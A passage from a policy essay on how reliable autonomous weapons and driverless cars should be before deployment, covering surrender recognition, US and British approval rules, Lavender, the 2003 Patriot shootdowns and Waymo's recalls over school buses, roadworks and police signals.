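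These experiments may exaggerate the problem for experienced operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks from their own work, perhaps because they had more reason to check the advice. None of these experiments involved surrender, so they show that supervision can fail but not how often it would fail in that setting.

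ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that must react quickly. A minimum would rule out instant approvals, but five seconds is less time than the cadets had to classify an aircraft, and a soldier trying to surrender may need longer to put down his rifle and leave cover. He could also surrender between the approval and the strike, so someone must still be able to call off the attack.

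### Certification instead of control at the moment of attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks it is a mistake to rely on human control at the moment of attack. In her Technology and Society article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. It could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact. She doubts that either gives people much real control when they are stressed, short of time and overloaded with information.

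In one of her examples, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi aircraft. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. People were in control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

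Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. At the strategic level, senior people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. At the design level, manufacturers and armed forces must prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies its targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings, but that no weapon relying on machine learning met it for moving or unexpected ones. She argues that if one ever did, armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

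The Tomahawk example shows why the scope of the certificate matters. The missile could not detect whether soldiers inside a target building were surrendering. For a weapon that targets people, the design test would have to measure how often the weapon fails to recognize surrender. Certification also does not answer Sparrow's objection that someone may have a duty to the particular person about to be attacked to check before attacking.

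Cummings concedes a more practical problem, that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Her later work on driverless cars strengthens this concern. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, published in February 2026, she reports that developers had not anticipated two types of failure that caused most of the crashes she analysed, and discovered them only after putting the cars on the road. She concludes that armed forces need physical test ranges as well as simulations. But even a good range cannot guarantee that testers will find every failure that would occur in war, so a certificate would have to be provisional.

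In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) also proposes barring generative AI from controlling weapons until people can model and predict its false outputs. This would exclude vision-language models that might otherwise use the wider scene to interpret an ambiguous gesture. Models have improved quickly, but a higher average score does not make their false outputs predictable, as her proposal requires.

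Certification can also weaken supervision. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). The experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but a misleading certificate would therefore make operators less likely to catch the weapon's errors.

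In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) wants mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially those likely to kill non-combatants. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) are closer to Cummings and would have commanders set a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk but leave more of its execution to machines. Both approaches need evidence of how often, and in what conditions, the weapon fails to recognise surrender, so that supervisors know which cases to check and commanders know what risk they have accepted.

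### Stating the threshold with its conditions

A deployment threshold should specify both a level of reliability and the conditions in which the weapon has demonstrated it. An approval might specify, with 95 percent confidence, that the weapon misses at most 1 percent of surrenders by people on foot in open ground, in daylight, within 200 metres and during the first ten minutes after launch. The same weapon could have a different approved miss rate for armoured vehicles and no approval for use in towns.

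The conditions should include the people who use the weapon. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a system is reliable only for a particular task, environment and user. A trained marine who keeps sand out of his rifle will get better results in a desert than a novice. If an operator is part of the weapon's safeguards, testers should measure the miss rate of the weapon and operator together, with the operator under a realistic workload.

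Restricting a weapon to clear weather works only if the weapon or its crew can detect a change in conditions and stop the attack, since a sandstorm can make the weapon unreliable within an hour. Changes in the share of people who have surrendered are harder to monitor. If a quiet front collapses and that share rises from 1 to 20 percent, a weapon that misses 10 percent of surrenders will attack 20 surrendered people per 1,000 encounters instead of one.

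## How armed forces approve systems and what accuracy they have accepted

American and British rules require evidence that an autonomous weapon is reliable before anyone uses it, but neither country has published a minimum accuracy. The published figures come mostly from journalists and accident investigators. They concern software that suggests targets and a missile system that shot down friendly aircraft, and none measures how well a machine recognises surrender.

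### The American directive, step by step

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) normally requires two reviews by senior officials for a weapon that selects its own targets. The weapon is tested between the reviews and monitored after the second.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must establish | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and a test plan exists | A "sufficient standard" in view of the possible consequences |
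| Testing | The service developing the weapon, with the department's test officials | The weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt to it | "Sufficient confidence" |
| Approval before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Tests were realistic, operators have adequate training, and lawyers have reviewed the weapon | Performance assessed in view of the possible consequences |
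| Monitoring in use | The service, with the department's test officials | Changes to the weapon or its surroundings have not made it unsafe | "Sufficient confidence" |

No stage of the approval process sets a numerical accuracy threshold. The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, but none appear to be public. The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. For AI, the testable requirements are those that implement the department's five ethical principles, which are much more general. One principle is that each AI capability should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses. Software that recognises surrender would almost certainly use AI, so it would fall under these more general requirements.

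The directive could require officials to record an accuracy figure for each weapon they approve, but it doesn't. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a gun that shoots down drones at sea and a robot that clears houses can do very different kinds of harm. The directive also doesn't mention surrender. Its closest provision requires the design and planned use to account for "risks to non-targets", which ought to include people who have surrendered.

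An approval stops covering a weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what officials reviewed. The directive also calls for engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways. Quick reprogramming conflicts with the limits on approval because test results apply only to the version tested. The directive therefore requires new tests after each change to check that "critical safety features" have not degraded. If nobody has listed surrender recognition among those features, an update could degrade surrender recognition and still pass.

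### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
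- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only weapons that attack objects, which the directive calls "materiel targets". An autonomous weapon designed to attack people therefore needs senior approval. But an aircraft counts as an object even with a pilot inside, so an exempt air-defence weapon can still kill people.

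The exemptions probably cover many of the weapons now entering service. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. Bullfrog is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator chooses each target. It is also exempt if it chooses targets itself under an operator's supervision while defending a base against a drone attack.

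The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole. Under a waiver, senior officials do not judge whether the test results are good enough, even though urgent need gives a service its strongest reason to accept weak results. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

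Little is known about how officials have used the process. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot infer an accuracy threshold from past approvals.

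Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version did not require this and never used the phrase. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgement when launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

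### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update that was still unpublished in early December. The memorandum also requires the department to review the directive every year. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for a plan that includes an AI test range. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but does not specify what a weapon must do or how often it may fail.

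*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's existing review process into law, require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators find surrenders that a weapon missed. But the bill gives much of the work to the office of the department's chief weapons tester, and the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

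The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon but would go further by having the department revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A separate draft amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for an unclassified report on whether AI systems had produced false positives or false negatives, and with what consequences. Few other official texts call for the two kinds of error to be reported separately.

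CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the directive should treat targeting software as a weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because a review of the drone alone would not cover the software that selects its targets. This is a good argument, but it leaves out software that only recommends targets to people, which armed forces already use.

Other changes in 2026 aim at speed. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memo meant to reform the department's slow process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December officials set deadlines for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare. Faster approval may not lower reliability, but without a published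 threshold nobody outside the department could tell whether it had.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it uses. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops. They have less reason to worry about a weapon that sometimes kills enemies who have surrendered, because that error does much less harm to their own side.

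### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own directives require a similar legal review. Lawyers review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

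The article doesn't prescribe a method for answering its legal question. It doesn't require a particular test, set a maximum error rate or oblige the state to publish the result, and no outside body checks the state's answer. Reliability still matters because reviewers have to know what a weapon will do in its expected use before they can decide whether that use is lawful. A reviewer could, for example, approve a weapon for use against ships at sea but not against infantry in towns. For infantry, the reviewer would need to know how often the weapon misses a surrender, and would then have to decide whether that rate was low enough without a legal limit to compare it with.

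Britain has joined the Protocol, so it must carry out these reviews. It also has a general policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, whose current version dates from November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording different forces use. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British publication for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A wider British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

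The British policy is stricter on one point. Britain considers it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without such human involvement, while the American directive lets officials approve a weapon that needs no operator after launch. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Britain accepts that limits set on a weapon's use before launch can count as human involvement.

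*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* also requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable and to perform within acceptable limits, which officials must keep under review. Like the Pentagon, the British government leaves those limits to be set for each system and publishes no general figure. A British official and an American official could therefore accept very different miss rates for the same robot while both following their rules.

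### Lavender and the 90 percent figure

The best-known accuracy figure that an army has reportedly accepted in war is for Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the army approved Lavender for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. The staff concluded that it was right about their links to Hamas in about 90 percent of cases.

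Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name, and the officers' check would not catch these errors if the person was a man.

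The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine independently whether each target met the legal definition. These accounts conflict about what the software did and how carefully people checked its output, and no public audit has settled which is right.

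On either account, Lavender advised officers, who decided on the strikes that pilots or other personnel carried out. It was therefore not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) classify software that analyses data for people as decision support, and caution that criticisms of one type of system may not apply to another. Human review could make 90 percent accuracy much less dangerous than it would be in a weapon that fired by itself. But if officers treated Lavender's output almost as an order, as some of Abraham's sources said, their review would have caught few of its mistakes.

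The reported figure is the share of marked people who had links to Hamas, so it doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed. It is also subject to sampling error. If Lavender had been wrong about 30 people in a sample of 300, its true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 mistakes among the 37,000 people it marked. This range is only an illustration because the exact sample size is unknown, and the army did not attack everyone on the list.

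The 90 percent figure also depends on the threshold in place during the check. One officer told Abraham that the number of people marked depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. If the army later lowered that threshold to produce more targets, the added names would probably have been less reliable than those in the sample, and the 90 percent figure would no longer have applied.

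If officers had attacked on Lavender's evidence alone, they would have accepted a 10 percent chance that each target was the wrong person. By the formula used earlier for surrender, such an attack makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. This calculation leaves out family members and neighbours who die in the same strike. And because the sample check tested for links to Hamas, even a score of 100 percent would not have shown whether a man was trying to surrender when the bomb fell.

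The US Army has accepted even lower accuracy. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Project Maven software was correct about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in snow. The corps used the software with people approving the targets. That can be reasonable if the software finds tanks that busy analysts would have overlooked and the analysts have time to reject its mistakes. The same accuracy would be far too low a threshold for a weapon that fires without human approval.

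### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When a machine's classification leads quickly to an attack, an error can kill friendly forces, as happened in two attacks in 2003 by Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile diving at its radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did, killing both airmen. In April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

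These aircraft, like other military aircraft, carried a transponder that could signal they were friendly by answering a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe. The British inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and it found that the missile battery lacked some of the codes it needed. The planned electronic surrender beacons could also fail at either the sender's end or the receiver's.

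The inquiry also criticised the rules by which Patriot recognised radar-seeking missiles. Its designers had based the rules on the many such missiles in use worldwide, which made them broader than the known Iraqi threat required. Broad rules make sense where enemy missiles are common, but nearly everything in the sky over Kuwait was friendly. The crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, with too little practice at spotting false alarms.

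The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, the system had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If it had two million, its two fatal errors amount to a rate of one in a million, which is too low for any realistic trial to establish. But if Patriot fired only at those nine missiles and two aircraft, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against its own side.

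More testing would not have been enough, because the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises and the board was puzzled that nobody had made the effort to fix it. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and it recommended more operator oversight and control in a war like the one in Iraq.

Patriot was a supervised weapon that defended people and bases by attacking objects. Under the 2023 directive, this use would probably have been exempt from senior review. The exemption is based on the assumption that machines that attack objects are less risky to people than machines that attack soldiers. That is usually right, but the three airmen were inside the aircraft that Patriot attacked.

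### The school in Minab

In the first days of the war between the United States and Iran in early 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. It reported that at least 175 people were killed, most of them children. According to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war and threats*, outdated intelligence probably led to the strike, which killed more than 165 people. NOTUS reported that the school was labelled as a military facility.

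None of this shows that AI chose the school. Democratic lawmakers wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking whether the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, had identified it as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked. Just Security, a website on law and national security, cautioned that it was not yet clear how much AI had contributed. NOTUS also says that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. Heavy use of AI in a campaign means it could have played a role in any one strike, but is not evidence that it did.

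If an old database entry caused the mistake, software that relied on the entry would have repeated it, as would a person who saw only that entry. A recent picture of children in a playground might have exposed the error to either. The speed of AI-assisted targeting could have left less time to look for such a picture, but this too remains unproven.

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because AI may produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval rule would therefore need to specify what a person has to check, and against which independent evidence. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out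 what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered Claude too unreliable. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth had ordered companies selling AI to the department to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

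Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but he objected that current frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

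Earlier that day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm the next day to decide. After Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

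If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide what Claude does than about what it should do at the time. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and military commanders are accountable for the use of force, and that a company should not be able to withdraw a tool that troops depend on. NSPM-11 later made this general policy. It requires officials to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with waivers of up to a year.

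"Any lawful use" is a weak safeguard because the law of war sets no maximum error rate. A contract with that term leaves the Pentagon to judge reliability in its own reviews, whose thresholds are not public. Anthropic's position has a similar gap, because Amodei did not specify in his statement how reliable a model would have to be or how to measure it. Later results from *Humanity's First Exam* support his concern, since even the best models did not consistently answer easy questions correctly. But those questions had nothing to do with weapons, and a narrow program built to recognise one kind of target might do much better than a general model like Claude.

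The department's testers could examine a complete weapon in realistic conditions, which Anthropic could not do alone, but Anthropic knows more about how its model was trained and where it tends to fail. With a published requirement, such as a maximum rate of missed surrenders in specified conditions, both could test whether the weapon meets the same standard, though they could still disagree about whether that standard was strict enough.

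## Driverless cars and the people who direct traffic

Driverless taxis already share public roads with police officers, road crews and school buses, so people can compare their record with that of human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes detailed figures. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet because a car that had stopped for a police officer's hand signal might set off again without permission.

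### Signals that override the ordinary rules

A driverless car mostly follows fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, going at green ones, keeping to its lane and not blocking other traffic. Some people are allowed to suspend these rules. A police officer can wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one. At roadworks, a flagger turns a paddle that reads "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other, and may send cars along the wrong side of the road. An American school-bus driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off, and traffic in both directions on an undivided road generally has to wait. Fire and ambulance crews close lanes with cones, parked vehicles or an outstretched arm.

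Signals from people directing traffic take priority because those people can see what the road's designers could not foresee. A traffic light keeps to its cycle even when a fire hose lies across the junction. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, puts the instructions of officials directing traffic above lights, signs, road markings and the ordinary rules. American state laws do much the same. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore posted rules and follow instructions instead.

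The car's software must respond correctly to a gesture as well as recognise it. The correct response is often something the car must never otherwise do, such as entering a junction on red. The car must also keep obeying until the person releases it, even if other rules in its software favour moving off. Several of Waymo's failures happened at that later stage.

### The careful driver in British and UN rules

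Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from existing law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. That standard excludes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so it is closer to Sparrow's reasonable expectation standard than to his empirical one.

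The Act turns this standard into a test for approval. The transport secretary must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself "safely" and "legally" in the places and circumstances where it would be approved to do so. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act gives no figure for either. The legal requirement is useful for human signals because failing to stop for an officer's raised hand is an offence even if the car hits nobody.

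UN Regulation 157 is much more precise but covers much less. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. Such a system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver could avoid. To make this testable, the regulation's guidance defines a model driver by its reaction times and braking limits. When another car cuts in, the model driver notices once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g.

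Testers can use these values to work out whether the model driver would have crashed in a given situation. Suppose the system's car is closing on the other car at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 13 metres before the model driver starts braking and by about another 11 metres during braking. If the gap was 30 metres when the other car began to cut in, the model driver would avoid a crash, so the system must too. If the gap was 15 metres, a crash would count as unavoidable.

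The model driver reacts to moving vehicles and doesn't interpret gestures. The regulation requires the system to hand control back to the driver for events including roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles, and the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. A taxi with nobody at the wheel cannot defer to a driver in this way. A similar model for hand signals would need a measurement of how often careful drivers understand them, as well as a reaction time.

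### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
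| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city tend to have more crashes per mile. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

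Outside researchers reached a similar result by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which of them a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall difference varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 3 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

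Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a car "safe". The human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo compares its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the road, but it has no crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The 82 percent therefore cannot show that the cars would meet the British standard.

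Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they leave fewer people to injure. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes with airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by about as much. This is a good reply, and the reduction is probably mostly real, but it applies only where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths, and that the figures are not meant to establish what is "safe enough". It makes that judgement separately, before releasing new software.

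The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This was the first known case of one particular fault in Waymo's software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements.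 After that change, a car could stop correctly for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

The car had therefore recognised the signal but given another rule priority over it. A trial that measured only how often the software detected stop arms could have missed this problem.

In one case, the Austin school district said, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (NPR, 2025). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses but still decided on a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no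 collisions.

The violations continued. On 24 November 2025, the regulator asked whether Waymo had stopped driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested after 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents and was repeating its request, while Atlanta's schools had recorded nine (Education Week, 2026).

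A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

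Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, so the average driver would be a poor standard for this signal. The British standard is a careful and competent driver, who would have waited, so a car held to that standard should wait too.

On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a count of citations leaves out any violations the police did not cite.

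### Roadworks, patrol cars and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in April and May 2026. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April, five more did so there on 19 April, and seven drove between the cones of lane closures in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to the recall report, quoted in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (McLaughlin, 2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Incidents would be expected to cluster like this when every car in a fleet has the same fault.

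Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and updated its software. By the end of July, the cars were due back on Bay Area freeways within days, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

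A day later, another car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a rolling roadblock like this, officers signal by how they drive, which a system trained only on hand gestures and paddles would not recognise.

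On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before its cars can return, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, but mentions no figure for what would be sufficient.

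Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided, and that it was working with the state to resume. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on ordinary streets. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it had no bearing on the state's decision.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy as of 30 November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned police hand signals. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, a car stops for an officer's gesture but then may not stay stopped and may enter the junction. The fault affected software older than an update of 17 September, so Waymo had a fix before it filed the recall.

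### A threshold for each class of signal

Total crash counts can hardly reveal a failure of this kind. If each of the 32 school-bus violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by January had injured somebody, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have dropped only from 82 to 79 percent. People would consider a fleet that had injured 32 children at bus stops unacceptable, but an official who looked only at the total would barely notice the difference.

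Regulators could set a threshold for each class of signal and require a car to meet all of them, so that good performance on other signals does not hide such a failure. They would first have to define what counts as obeying a signal.

| Signal | Most dangerous error | What testers would score |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's or flagger's "stop" | Driving on, or setting off early | Whether the car waits until the person releases it |
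| Officer's wave through a red light | Going when nobody waved the car on | False recognitions, and the delay after real waves |
| School-bus stop arm | Passing while the arm is out | The whole stop, including any advice from a remote assistant |
| Closed lane or rolling roadblock | Entering the lane or overtaking | Whether the car stays out at freeway speed |
| Emergency crew clearing a route | Blocking the crew | How long the car takes to move |

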